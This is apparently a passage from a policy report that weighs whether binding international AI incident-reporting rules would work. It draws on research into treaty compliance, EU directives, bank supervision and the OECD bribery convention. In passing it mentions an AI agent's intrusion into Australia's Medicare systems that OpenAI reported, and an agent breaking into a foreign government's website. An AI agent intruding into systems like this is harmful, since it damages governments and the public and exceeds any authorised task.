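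Defenders of national rules argue more convincingly that states can align their rules voluntarily and still make them binding on companies. The EU and California imposed their reporting duties without a treaty, and Australia plans to do the same. On this view, OpenAI's delay shows that Australia needed a law, which it could have passed at any time. Many other countries could have done so too, but Schwab and colleagues found that the jurisdictions they examined place almost no binding duties on the companies that build the models.

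## Whether binding rules change practice when enforcement stays national

Both sides accept that a national law can bind an AI company, but they disagree about what an international obligation would add if each government still decided how strictly to enforce it. Scholars of international relations had much the same argument in the 1990s about arms control, trade and pollution, and later researchers have tried to measure the effect of such obligations.

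### Compliance as the normal case

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made the classic case for optimism about compliance with treaties. They openly assume that states generally try to keep their treaties. The lawyer Louis Henkin had claimed that nearly every state keeps nearly all its obligations nearly all the time, and others repeated this without offering evidence. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could find any. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to weigh one record against the other. The cynical view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test.

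They do give reasons for preferring their assumption. Governments have limited time, so officials follow an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again every year. An official who wants to break a treaty openly has to persuade colleagues whose routines depend on it. States also consent to treaties, usually after long internal bargaining that shapes how officials see the national interest. Before the talks on protecting the ozone layer, for example, nine other American government bodies had to clear the State Department's draft position.

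On this view, states usually fall short because the text was vague, the government lacked money or staff, or social and economic conditions changed in ways it could not control, not because they decided to cheat. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement*, a 2006 paper, quotes Chayes and Chayes's verdict that devising sanctions for treaties is "largely a waste of time".

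Some of the gaps in AI enforcement fit this account. For instance, nothing suggests that the EU member states that were late in notifying their AI Act contact points were defying Brussels. But lack of capacity is a weaker excuse for a rich host state, which can hire inspectors if it wants to.

States can also comply fully with a rule that doesn't solve the problem. Chayes and Chayes mention that the parties to the whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI treaty that copied the EU's or California's definition of an incident could fail in the same way, since the Medicare intrusion probably met neither definition.

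### Treaties that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with international agreements, but think this is weak evidence about whether enforcement matters. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. States may likewise comply because their agreements require little of them.

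States avoid agreements that they expect someone to break, so they may comply with a treaty only because it is easy to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore look at the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Depth matters because a more demanding rule usually increases the gain from cheating. Suppose the two states with AI developers from the case for a binding minimum choose every year how strictly to enforce. Each gets 3 if both enforce strictly, 4 if it alone is lax, and 2 if both are lax. When one state cheats for a year, the other responds by being lax too for a while, and each state values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's. The cheating state gains 1 at once and then loses 1 in each year of retaliation. After discounting, one year of retaliation means a loss of 0.95, which is slightly too little to deter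 cheating. Two years mean a loss of about 1.85, which is enough.

If the rule becomes more demanding and a state's gain from breaking it rises from 1 to 5, retaliation must last six years to deter cheating. If the gain exceeds 19, even permanent retaliation does not deter it.

These payoffs are invented, but Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

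Their historical cases mostly fit. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement, had no strong enforcement provisions, but it also let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%, roughly as both superpowers had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The naval treaty that the great powers made in Washington after the First World War was much more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were nearly 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced. A lack of capacity does not easily explain these violations. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about.

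In trade, enforcement grew stronger as commitments grew deeper. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state that lost a dispute could veto the finding, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, approves retaliation unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement.

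Downs and colleagues have trouble explaining the arms treaties around the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. They set these treaties aside because the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. That is reasonable for the later agreements, but less so for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the superpowers signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. They grant that deep agreements with little enforcement exist, but claim that many of the agreements worth having will need more enforcement.

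For AI, this means a small penalty might be enough to get states to keep an easy promise, such as a duty to warn other countries. Evidence that they keep such a promise would not show that they will keep a harder one, such as a limit on what their companies may build.

### Who joins a treaty

The orchestra story is an example of a selection problem, which affects almost every attempt to measure what treaties do. Suppose ten of 20 states already make AI companies report incidents within 15 days, and a new treaty requires exactly that. Nine of those ten join, along with one state that lacks the rule and never adopts it. The rule is then in force in 90% of member states and 10% of the others. The treaty appears to have made a large difference, although no state has changed its law.

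If California's and the EU's existing rules became a treaty tomorrow, American and European compliance would look excellent and would be no evidence that the treaty had worked. Comparing each state's practice before and after it joined would show that nothing had changed. But that comparison fails when a government joins just as it was about to change its practice anyway, because the change would look like an effect of the treaty.

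Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. A repressive government may sign a human rights treaty to win favour abroad while its conduct is deteriorating, and in a simple comparison the treaty would appear to have caused the deterioration. A compliance rate, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of a treaty's effect unless a researcher can estimate what the same states would have done without the treaty.

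### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues pooled the research on this question in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

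The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, pollution and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). The team then averaged the results by field and tested which treaty features were associated with better results.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no significant effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. The largest fall in child labour was associated with GATT, a trade agreement.

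Outside trade and finance, treaties with a way to punish states, such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body, had better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This weakens the case for several of the AI proposals, which rely heavily on shared incident reports and common assessments. It also contradicts Chayes and Chayes, who put transparency near the centre of their strategy.

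However, the finding about enforcement rests on very few treaties. According to CTV News, two of the five environmental treaties in the analysis had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security did. Outside trade and finance, the comparison is therefore between two environmental treaties and 31 treaties without enforcement mechanisms. Something else those two share, such as a problem that was cheap to solve, could account for their success. Selection could also explain it, because states may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

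Poirier reports in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked equally well with or without enforcement mechanisms, which nine of the 20 had. Trade treaties may not need them because a country can respond to a partner's higher tariffs by raising its own. AI safety rules offer no such simple response. If the United States stopped enforcing them, Germany would not hurt it by failing to enforce them on German AI companies. A duty to exchange warnings is closer to trade, because a government can stop warning a partner that never warns it. That might work between the United States and China, but Australia, which hosts no frontier developer, would have few warnings to withhold.

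### Problems with pooling the treaties

An average of results for a tariff agreement and the Geneva Conventions may describe neither. The Z-statistic makes this worse because it mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the data. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and another cuts it by 20%, with a standard error of 10. The first scores 4 and the second scores 2, although the second treaty's cut was ten times as large. Trade researchers have decades of detailed figures for many countries, which could explain part of the advantage of trade treaties.

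A non-significant average does not prove that the treaties failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties in the weaker fields may have had too few rigorous studies to show a benefit. The analysis covers 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties they count, or about 0.02%, and researchers probably did not pick those 53 at random. Pooling also cannot fix the selection problem in the original studies, because averaging 30 studies that share the same bias gives an estimate that looks precise but is still wrong.

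The researchers planned in their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, to compare treaties by field and by enforcement mechanism, so they did not choose these comparisons after seeing the results. The protocol counted "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, but Poirier describes the mechanisms in the finished study as specific sanctions or consequences that a court, committee or other legal authority can deliver. The result therefore does not rule out that public criticism works.

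The team's most surprising finding was that effects were largest in studies that measured them from a treaty's signature, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from entry into force, as Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The researchers suspect that negotiation itself changes how governments behave, through publicity and contact between officials. If so, this weakens the case for a *binding* minimum, because governments can also negotiate a non-binding declaration in public. But the same pattern would appear if governments sign treaties once they have already decided to change.

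Smaller groups of countries also seemed to do better than large ones, perhaps because seeking consensus among many states weakens the text. This slightly favours an agreement among the main host states, or among the 22 governments behind the leaders' call, over one that the whole UN negotiates.

All of this concerns penalties on states, so it is almost no help in understanding what happens when states adopt the same rule but enforce it differently against companies. The best evidence on that comes from financial regulation.

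### The same EU directives in different countries

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016), in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, studied two EU directives, one against market abuse such as insider trading and one on what companies must disclose to investors. Every member state had to adopt both, and national authorities enforced them. (The EU later added a separate directive on criminal penalties for market abuse.)

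The researchers measured practice by liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Dealers who suspect that the other party has inside information protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. If the directives reduced insider trading and improved disclosure, that gap should narrow and trading should become cheaper.

Simply comparing markets before and after the directives would not have worked, because other things were changing at the same time. But countries adopted the directives on different dates, for reasons such as the pace of their legislatures. At any moment, then, the researchers could compare countries that had adopted a directive with countries that had not yet done so. Suppose that trading costs fall from 2.0% to 1.7% in a country that has just adopted it, and from 2.0% to 1.9% over the same months in one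 that is still waiting. The second country's fall of 0.1 points stands in for whatever was affecting all of Europe, and the remaining 0.2 points are the estimated effect of the directive. (These figures are invented.)

Liquidity rose significantly after adoption. This is good evidence for supporters of a binding minimum, because a common rule changed how markets worked even though each country enforced it separately. The selection problem is also much smaller than in most treaty research, since member states could not opt out.

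The gains were larger, however, in countries that implemented the directives more strictly or already had strict securities regulation. Countries that started with weaker regulation did not catch up, and Christensen and colleagues conclude that harmonising the rules made countries diverge more. For example, if trading costs fall from 1.0% to 0.7% in a strict country and from 2.0% to 1.9% in a lax one, both improve, but the gap between them grows from 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. A minimum standard for AI could similarly help most where regulators are already competent and leave the weakest enforcers further behind.

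The evidence for this second finding is weaker than for the first. The dates of adoption were plausibly accidental, but a country with active securities regulators probably also has better courts and more experienced investors, which could explain part of the larger gains. The directives also tightened existing law, since EU and national rules already banned insider trading and required financial reporting, as Leuz (2011) points out in a summary of an earlier version of the paper. Most countries have no AI reporting rule to tighten, and nobody knows whether a first rule has more or less effect than a stricter second one.

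### The same bank under two supervisors

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, came closer to isolating the enforcer's effect. A state regulator and a federal agency take turns examining each state-chartered American bank on a fixed rotation, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with assets under $10 billion from 1996 to 2010.

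Under the rotation, federal and state examiners assess the same bank, and neither the bank nor the examiner chooses when. A consistent difference between their ratings must therefore come mostly from the supervisors. In most comparisons of regulators, differences between the banks they examine would distort the result. If federal examiners visited only troubled banks, for example, their ratings would be harsher even if they judged exactly as state examiners did.

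Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did under identical rules. State supervisors then partly undid this by upgrading banks more often when their turn came to examine them.

Under federal supervision, banks also reported worse asset quality, including more bad loans, and held more capital relative to their risks, according to a 2012 version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues. Part of this may reflect more honest accounting rather than safer banking, but that is still relevant to reporting duties, because banks seem to have admitted to more bad loans when a tougher examiner was looking. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, although this comparison between states is weaker evidence than comparing the same bank under different supervisors.

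In 2012, Agarwal and colleagues thought industry influence over regulators could explain some of the differences. By 2013, they attributed the differences to how much supervisors cared about the local economy and to the money and staff supervisors had. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that state officials were going easy on future employers.

Both remaining explanations apply fairly directly to AI. California's budget depends heavily on investment in AI companies, so its officials have good reason to worry about harming them. Most authorities that would enforce AI rules are also short of staff, a problem Chayes and Chayes would recognise. Money and training can fix the staff shortage, but training will not make officials care less about local jobs.

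### What carries over to rival states

In both financial studies, enforcement differed even though the enforcers worked under a higher authority. The European Commission can take a member state to court, and a lenient American state examiner knows that a federal examiner will look at the same bank next time. A treaty between the United States and China would have neither check, and each government would have military as well as economic reasons to protect its companies. Enforcement would probably differ more than it did among American bank supervisors, though the "almost twice" figure from that study can't be applied to AI.

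The room for leniency also depends on the type of duty. A bank rating depends largely on judgement, so an examiner can be generous without breaking any rule. A 15-day deadline leaves much less room, because anyone who has both dates can check whether it was met. In AI reporting, the room for leniency lies mostly in deciding whether an event was serious enough to require a report. A broad and simple definition of a reportable event would therefore probably do more to make enforcement consistent than a shorter deadline.

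Rival states might also notice some failures that bank customers could not. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's website, that government has its own server logs and a strong reason to complain. But Australia did not notice the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI reported it, and a dangerous test inside a laboratory may leave no trace abroad.

The American rotation worked as a check because the tougher supervisor could examine the bank without the other's permission. International peer review and outside audits are meant to provide a similar check, but usually with the consent of the state concerned. For AI, the nearest equivalent today is the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents from a Californian developer that sells in Europe, whether or not California is investigating.

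## Harmonised criminal penalties in the European Union

The European Union has probably gone further than any other group of states in harmonising criminal penalties, including those for drug trafficking, environmental crime and market abuse. Its directives are enforceable in court, but national judges still decide each sentence. If common penalties change practice anywhere while enforcement stays national, they should do so in the EU.

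### What Article 83 allows

The EU's power over criminal law comes from Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since December 2009. Its first paragraph allows directives that set "minimum rules" on offences and sanctions for particularly serious crime with a cross-border dimension. The treaty's list of these areas of crime is exhaustive, as *10 Years after Lisbon* points out, and includes terrorism, drug trafficking, corruption, money laundering and computer crime. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, can add to the list only by unanimous vote and with the European Parliament's consent.

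The second paragraph also lets the EU set minimum rules on offences and sanctions in a policy area whose rules it has already harmonised, if these prove "essential" for making the policy effective. Lawyers call this the annex competence. It covers environmental crime and market abuse, and could arguably cover AI, since the AI Act harmonises the rules on AI systems. The EU might then require every member state to criminalise concealing a serious AI incident, but it would have to show that administrative fines were not enough.

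Article 83 does not let the EU fix the sentence in a case or tell prosecutors whom to charge. A government can also halt the procedure if it thinks a draft directive would damage fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. If the disagreement lasts, the treaty's *Part Three Union Policies and Internal Actions* lets at least nine states go ahead without the others. Some lawyers still think the EU does too much. Kaiafa-Gbandi argues in *The Post-Lisbon approach towards the main features of substantive criminal law* that EU directives often exceed the limits of Article 83.

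Two of the instruments below are older than Article 83, which affects how much can be concluded from them. The EU adopted its drug trafficking rules in 2004 as a framework decision, an earlier type of instrument that bound member states but could not be enforced in court by the Commission until December 2014. For their first ten years, the rules were therefore closer to a treaty than to a modern directive.

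### Drug trafficking: identical cases, different sentences

Framework Decision 2004/757 required states to set the maximum prison sentence for a basic drug supply offence at no less than one to three years, with higher levels for aggravated offences. The basic requirement was easy to meet. According to the EU drug agency (EMCDDA) report *Drug trafficking penalties across the European Union* (2017), national maximums for the basic offence ranged from one year to life. Eight countries had a maximum of three years or less, while Ireland, Cyprus, Malta and the United Kingdom (then a member) allowed life imprisonment for some basic offences.

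The Commission evaluated the framework decision in 2009 and 2013. The EMCDDA reports that both evaluations found "no significant impacts" on prosecutions, convictions or sentencing.

National court statistics differ too much to compare, so between late 2013 and early 2014 the agency asked 150 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers from 26 countries what they would expect to happen in the same eight invented cases. The offender was always an adult with no previous convictions who was not addicted, carried no weapon, had no link to organised crime and did not confess. Only the drug and the amount changed between cases. The table gives the lowest and highest national medians for the four larger amounts.

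| Offence | Expected sentence | Expected time in prison |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 10 kg of cannabis resin | Under 1 year (Denmark) to 12 years (Greece, Lithuania, Slovakia) | Under 1 year to 9 years |
| Supplying 1 kg of amphetamine | Under 1 year (France, Netherlands) to 15 years (Greece, Slovakia) | Under 1 year to 11 years |
| Supplying 1 kg of cocaine | Under 1 year (France, Netherlands) to 17 years (Greece) | Under 1 year to 12 years |
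| Supplying 1 kg of heroin | Under 2 years (France, Netherlands) to 20 years (Greece) | Under 1 year to 12 years |

Differences between national statutes explain part of this gap. For a kilogram of heroin, Belgium and Luxembourg allowed at most five years in prison, while Slovakia required at least fifteen. But the statute was often a poor guide to the likely sentence. Irish law allowed life for supplying 100 grams of cocaine, but Irish practitioners expected two to five years. Most countries set the same penalty range for 100 grams of a drug as for a kilogram, yet practitioners often expected a sentence twice as long for the kilogram. The EMCDDA concluded that for first-time offenders the statutory minimum predicts the sentence better than the maximum does. The comparative study that Satzger drew on found much the same, but the EU has mostly harmonised the maximum.

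The survey is rough. National experts picked the respondents, between three and fourteen per country, and three countries had no judges among their respondents. Greece has the highest or joint highest expected sentence in every row of the table, but its figures come from only three respondents. Practitioners within the same country also disagreed. For a kilogram of amphetamine, Irish answers ranged from one year to ten. Some answers fell below the legal minimum. Because the agency did not put the same cases to practitioners before 2004, the survey shows how far apart the countries were a decade later, but not whether they had moved closer together.

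Detailed sentencing guidelines may help narrow differences in sentencing. Practitioners from the same country tended to agree more where such guidelines existed. Unlike a maximum penalty, a guideline gives the decision-maker a starting point. Dutch prosecutors, for instance, must follow their guidelines when requesting a sentence unless exceptional circumstances justify a departure, and judges rarely stray far from the request.

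### Environmental crime: a directive without numbers

Directive 2008/99 required states to make serious breaches of 72 EU environmental laws a crime by December 2010. The Commission had proposed maximum prison terms of at least five years for the worst offences, and maximum fines of at least €750,000 for companies. The final text left out those figures after the Court of Justice ruled that the EU had no power to set them under the treaties of the time. It required only "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties.

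Even so, most states raised their penalties. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Directive 2008/99/EC* (2020) reports that France raised its maximum prison term for some wildlife and habitat offences from two years to six, and the maximum fine from €30,000 to €300,000. Germany raised its maximum fine for companies from €1 million to €10 million. Italy, Czechia, Spain, Luxembourg and Slovakia introduced criminal liability for companies in 2010 or later, although the directive allowed administrative liability instead.

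Some states changed their laws because the Commission checked them. After a 2013 study of national laws, it contacted 23 states about their definitions and penalties, and 18 amended their legislation. Of the nine states it questioned specifically about penalty levels, six raised them and three gave explanations that it accepted. But it never opened formal proceedings over penalties, because the directive set no specific level and the Commission saw no prospect of winning without one. The supervisor could therefore get laws changed by asking, unless a state had a plausible excuse.

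National laws became stricter but not more alike. The Commission found that increases in prison terms seemed to have widened the differences between states. By 2020, the maximum fine for an individual who caused serious pollution was €25,000 in Bulgaria and €3.6 million in Austria.

The directive also let each state decide what counted as the "substantial damage" that made pollution a crime. Czechia set the threshold at about €20,000, counting the offender's gain, the cost of repair and the value of what was damaged. Austria required long-lasting deterioration of soil, water or air. A spill that cost €30,000 to clean up and left no trace after a month could be a crime in Czechia but not in Austria. The AI Act's phrase "serious harm to property or the environment" is similarly open to differing interpretations, but the Commission can issue guidance on it and the AI Office will apply it directly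 to some companies.

### What happened in court

The Commission obtained conviction figures from 17 states and charted six of them from 2008 to 2018. Convictions rose in Spain and, to a lesser extent, in Portugal. They fell in Germany and Croatia and stayed roughly level in Czechia and Latvia. If the directive had driven convictions, they should have moved in the same direction in all six states.

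The Commission's explanations are mostly specific to each country. Most Spanish convictions were for planning and land-use crimes, which the directive does not necessarily cover. Portugal had specialised police units and active environmental groups. Czech authorities dealt with 99% of environmental violations under administrative law. In Germany, observers blamed the decline on ineffective inspections, limited resources and other priorities. In Croatia, an EU-backed project costing €1.1 million had trained inspectors, police and judges, yet cases still seemed to fail once they reached a judge.

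Courts varied widely in how often they used prison. In 2010, the year of the transposition deadline, Germany recorded 1,411 convictions for environmental crime and 51 prison sentences (under 4%), while Croatia recorded 344 convictions and 201 prison sentences (58%). The two countries may define environmental crime differently, and the directive could not yet have had much effect. The 2020 evaluation found that most environmental crimes across the EU led to fines rather than prison. Police and judicial officials told the Commission that the penalties in law were sufficient and that the problem was how courts applied them.

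Almost 70% of respondents to the Commission's targeted questionnaire had seen no change in the number of staff enforcing environmental criminal law, including in states that had just created new offences. When it proposed a replacement directive, the European Commission (2021) said that the number of cases successfully investigated and sentenced had remained very low for ten years.

### The 2024 directive and its missed deadline

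The replacement uses the power that the EU gained in 2009. *Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2024) requires states to set a maximum prison sentence of at least ten years for certain deliberate offences that kill someone, and at least eight for those that destroy a large ecosystem or do comparable lasting damage. The maximum must be at least five years for most other deliberate offences and at least three for a few, such as illegal wildlife trade. The directive also lists for states the factors that courts should consider in deciding whether damage is "substantial", including how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

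How much these figures change depends on the offence. By the national maximums in the 2020 evaluation, nearly every state already allowed five years or more in prison for serious pollution, except Czechia, France and two of Belgium's regions. For illegal waste shipments, the maximum was below five years in twelve member states and most of Belgium. It was one year in Austria, Czechia and Spain, and six months in Luxembourg. The new directive therefore requires the largest changes to national law on waste, and any effect on courts should be easiest to see there.

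States had until 21 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* lists 23 states that had not reported doing so in full. Only Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland and Italy are not listed, and Denmark has an opt-out from EU criminal law, so at most three states met the deadline. The 23 then had two months to reply before the Commission could take the next step towards court.

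The number of late states overstates the problem, because a state counts as late even if it has passed nine-tenths of the required law, or has passed all of it but not notified the Commission. In the same round, the Commission sent letters to all 27 states over a directive on the energy performance of buildings. Still, the late states had functioning legislatures, two years' notice and a court with authority over them, which is more than a treaty on AI incidents could rely on.

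### Market abuse and the trouble with counting sanctions

The third case is Directive 2014/57, on insider dealing and related offences. EIPA (2023), a training institute for European officials, lists it among the directives based on the annex competence. It requires member states to set a maximum prison term of at least four years for serious insider dealing and market manipulation, and at least two years for unlawfully disclosing inside information. Unlike the 2008 environmental directive, it specified prison terms from the start.

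The market abuse directive is a hard case to learn from because national regulators can also impose administrative fines for market abuse under a separate EU regulation. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, publishes the administrative and criminal sanctions that national authorities impose. Administrative fines do not depend on the maximum prison term, so a rise in the overall total would not show that the directive had worked. A single very large fine can also make up most of the amount for a year.

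A fair test would compare criminal sentences for insider dealing in states that had to raise their maximum to four years with sentences in states where it was already that high. The liquidity gains that Christensen and colleagues measured are not evidence about the effect of harmonised criminal penalties, because they came from earlier directives that did not harmonise them.

### Whether harmonised penalties deter

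People who call for common penalties have at least three goals: to reduce crime, eliminate safe havens, and make it easier for police and courts to cooperate. A penalty could achieve one of these and fail at the others, so it helps to consider each goal separately.

The evidence on deterrence is close to useless, as the figures for illegal waste shipments show. Member states recorded 1,044 illegal shipments in 2010 and 785 in 2011, the first year after the transposition deadline for the 2008 directive. Belgium's count alone fell from 392 to 66, a bigger drop than the EU's as a whole. Such an abrupt fall in one country more likely reflects a change in inspections or record-keeping than a drop in smuggling. Recorded totals also vary widely between countries, with 942 illegal shipments in the Netherlands over six years and one in Spain.

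Inspection results are slightly better evidence, because they give violations as a share of shipments checked. The share was 21.4% in 2008–2011, 32% in 2012–2013 and 16.6% in 2014–2015. But different countries took part each time, and many of the violations were for missing paperwork.

Wildlife seizures seem to point the other way, but their rise from 667 in 2011 to 5,644 in 2017 partly reflects a change in the data source. The 2017 figure comes from a shared database that had already recorded about 2,500 seizures a year for 2007–2011, so the increase is closer to a doubling than to an eightfold rise. More seizures can also mean more smuggling or better customs work.

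The Commission concluded that there was little evidence that the directive had reduced illegal trade, and that environmental crime had more likely grown. The EMCDDA found no clear evidence that higher penalties deter drug trafficking either more or less effectively than lower ones. Neither result is surprising, because many maximum penalties rose while the number of people looking for offences mostly stayed the same.

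### Whether they end safe havens

The safe-haven argument, the EU's version of the race to the bottom, is that if one state punishes an offence lightly, offenders will move there. The Commission used this argument to justify the 2008 directive but did not name a state that had become a haven.

Twelve years later it still had no evidence of companies moving to a member state because penalties were low there. Environmental groups, which had good reason to cite an example, did not know of any, and complained about weak enforcement in most states. The EMCDDA thought drug traffickers might choose routes through lenient countries, but noted that profit, the risk of detection, trusted partners and good infrastructure might also matter.

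This evidence somewhat weakens the case for harmonising AI penalties to stop developers from relocating. A company that needs data centres, specialised staff and large amounts of capital is unlikely to move because of the difference between a three-year and a five-year maximum sentence. The evidence weakens the case for harmonising duties less. All the EU states had environmental laws by then, so it shows little about how a company would choose between a country with an AI reporting duty and one without. The Commission also could not compare the sentences that states actually imposed, which may partly explain why it found no havens.

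### Whether they make cooperation easier

Minimum maximum penalties make most sense as a tool for cooperation between states, because the maximum in the statute affects which cooperation rules apply, whatever sentence the judge later imposes. Under the European arrest warrant, a state can normally ask another to hand over a suspect only if the offence carries a maximum prison sentence of at least twelve months. For 32 listed types of crime, including drug trafficking, environmental crime and computer crime, the other state may not refuse on the ground that the conduct is legal under its own law if the maximum is at least three years. The EU's order for obtaining evidence from another state uses a similar three-year test.

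Suppose a Luxembourg prosecutor seeks the arrest of a suspect in an illegal waste shipment who has fled to Spain. Under Luxembourg's old maximum sentence of six months, the offence was too minor for a warrant to bring the suspect to trial. With a five-year maximum, it qualifies easily, even if the court later imposes a fine. The 2024 directive requires a maximum sentence of at least three years for every deliberate offence on its main list.

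Recorded cooperation has been more modest. Eurojust, the agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, handled 64 environmental cases between 2004 and April 2017, about one in 300 of its total, although it says it recorded many others under different types of crime. Some of the 64 cases predate the directive, so states could cooperate without it. Environmental arrest warrants and joint investigations did increase after 2008, and Eurojust credited a 2016 EU action plan on wildlife trafficking with the increase.

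Europol, the EU's police agency, had 23 environmental cases in 2017 and 261 in 2018. The directive had been due in national law since 2010, so it cannot explain the timing. The rise came after the member states made environmental crime a joint priority in May 2017 and Europol set up a team for it. The Commission argues that the team could take on these cases only because every state already treated the conduct as criminal. That is probably right for some cases, and it would make the common offence necessary for cooperation but far from sufficient.

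The 2024 directive deals with cooperation more directly. The *Eurojust Note on Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2026), from the EJN, the EU's network of judicial contact points, introduces a guide to the directive's provisions that affect cross-border cases.

For AI, this is the strongest of the three arguments. Extradition between countries outside the EU usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both. If Australia creates its "failure to prevent" offence and the United States has nothing similar, Australia could charge an executive in San Francisco but would have little prospect of extraditing that person. A shared offence would remove one obstacle, though the American government could still decline to help. It would do less for prompt warnings, since governments can share those without a criminal case.

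### The defenders' reply

Supporters of harmonised penalties can argue that nobody has properly tried them. The 2008 directive set no penalty levels, so its failure to make sentences more similar across member states is not evidence against setting them. The Commission reached the same conclusion, and in 2020 it suggested adding minimum levels for the maximum penalties in national law.

That argument works well for environmental crime but less well for drugs, where the 2004 framework decision did set penalty levels and two evaluations found no significant effect on sentencing. Those levels were too low to matter, and no court could enforce them at the time. But a higher maximum would also have little effect where judges do not sentence near it. In the EMCDDA's survey, practitioners in some countries that allowed life imprisonment expected sentences of only a few years.

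They also reply that the data are too poor to show failure. Only ten states could supply any conviction figures for the years before the 2008 directive took effect, and each counted environmental crime in its own way. Prosecutors also often charge polluters with other offences. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the company's former chief executive faced charges of fraud and unfair competition, so the case would not appear in the environmental statistics. A moderate improvement in enforcement could therefore have gone unnoticed.

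The lack of conviction data weakens the claim that harmonised penalties have no effect, but it is not evidence that they have one. It also doesn't affect the evidence that never depended on conviction counts, such as the unchanged staffing or the jump in Europol's cases once governments made them a priority. The data are missing partly because the EU left enforcement to the states without asking them to report on it. The Commission suggested in 2020 that a new directive should require yearly statistics on investigations, prosecutions and sanctions, and the 2024 directive requires states to collect them. If they do, researchers will be able to check whether waste smugglers get longer sentences than before in Luxembourg and Austria, which had to raise their maximum sentences, and whether the same change appears in Germany and Italy, which did not have to.

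## Foreign bribery and money laundering as tests of criminal harmonisation

Outside the EU, a government that restrains its own AI companies can't count on a court to make rival governments do the same. Governments already have this problem with companies that bribe foreign officials and banks that handle criminals' money. They dealt with bribery through a binding treaty, but the most influential international rules on money laundering are not a treaty.

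### Punishing one's own exporters

In 1977 the United States became the first country to make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) relies on extraterritorial enforcement, which means punishing conduct abroad under one's own law. American companies complained that their competitors could go on bribing, and in 1988 Congress told the president to negotiate similar rules with other wealthy countries. The result was the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, agreed in 1997 and in force since 1999. For two decades the United States had been the strict state among lax ones, the worst position in the game described earlier. It got out of that position by binding its competitors to similar rules while keeping its own law.

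Article 3 of the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive criminal penalties" for foreign bribery. The range of penalties must be comparable to the range for bribing the country's own officials, but the article sets no number of years. A state that allows ten years in prison for bribing one of its own ministers must allow a similar sentence for bribing a foreign one. This avoids Asp's objection to EU penalty levels, because each country keeps its own ranking of offences.

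Article 5 of the OECD text is more unusual because it limits enforcement discretion directly. Each party investigates and prosecutes under its own rules, but must not be influenced by the national economic interest, relations with another state, or the identity of the person or company involved. These are the main reasons a government might have for sparing a valuable AI developer. But no international court hears complaints that a state has broken Article 5.

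The parties rely on peer review instead, evaluating each other's laws and enforcement. Phase 1, which began in 1997, checked the wording of national laws, and Phase 2 checked whether states applied them correctly. Phase 3 began in 2010 and examined how governments had handled particular cases, with visits to the country under review. That country cannot veto the report, which the OECD publishes. The reports can be harsh. The report on Australia criticised the country because 28 referrals to the federal police had produced only one case that led to prosecutions.

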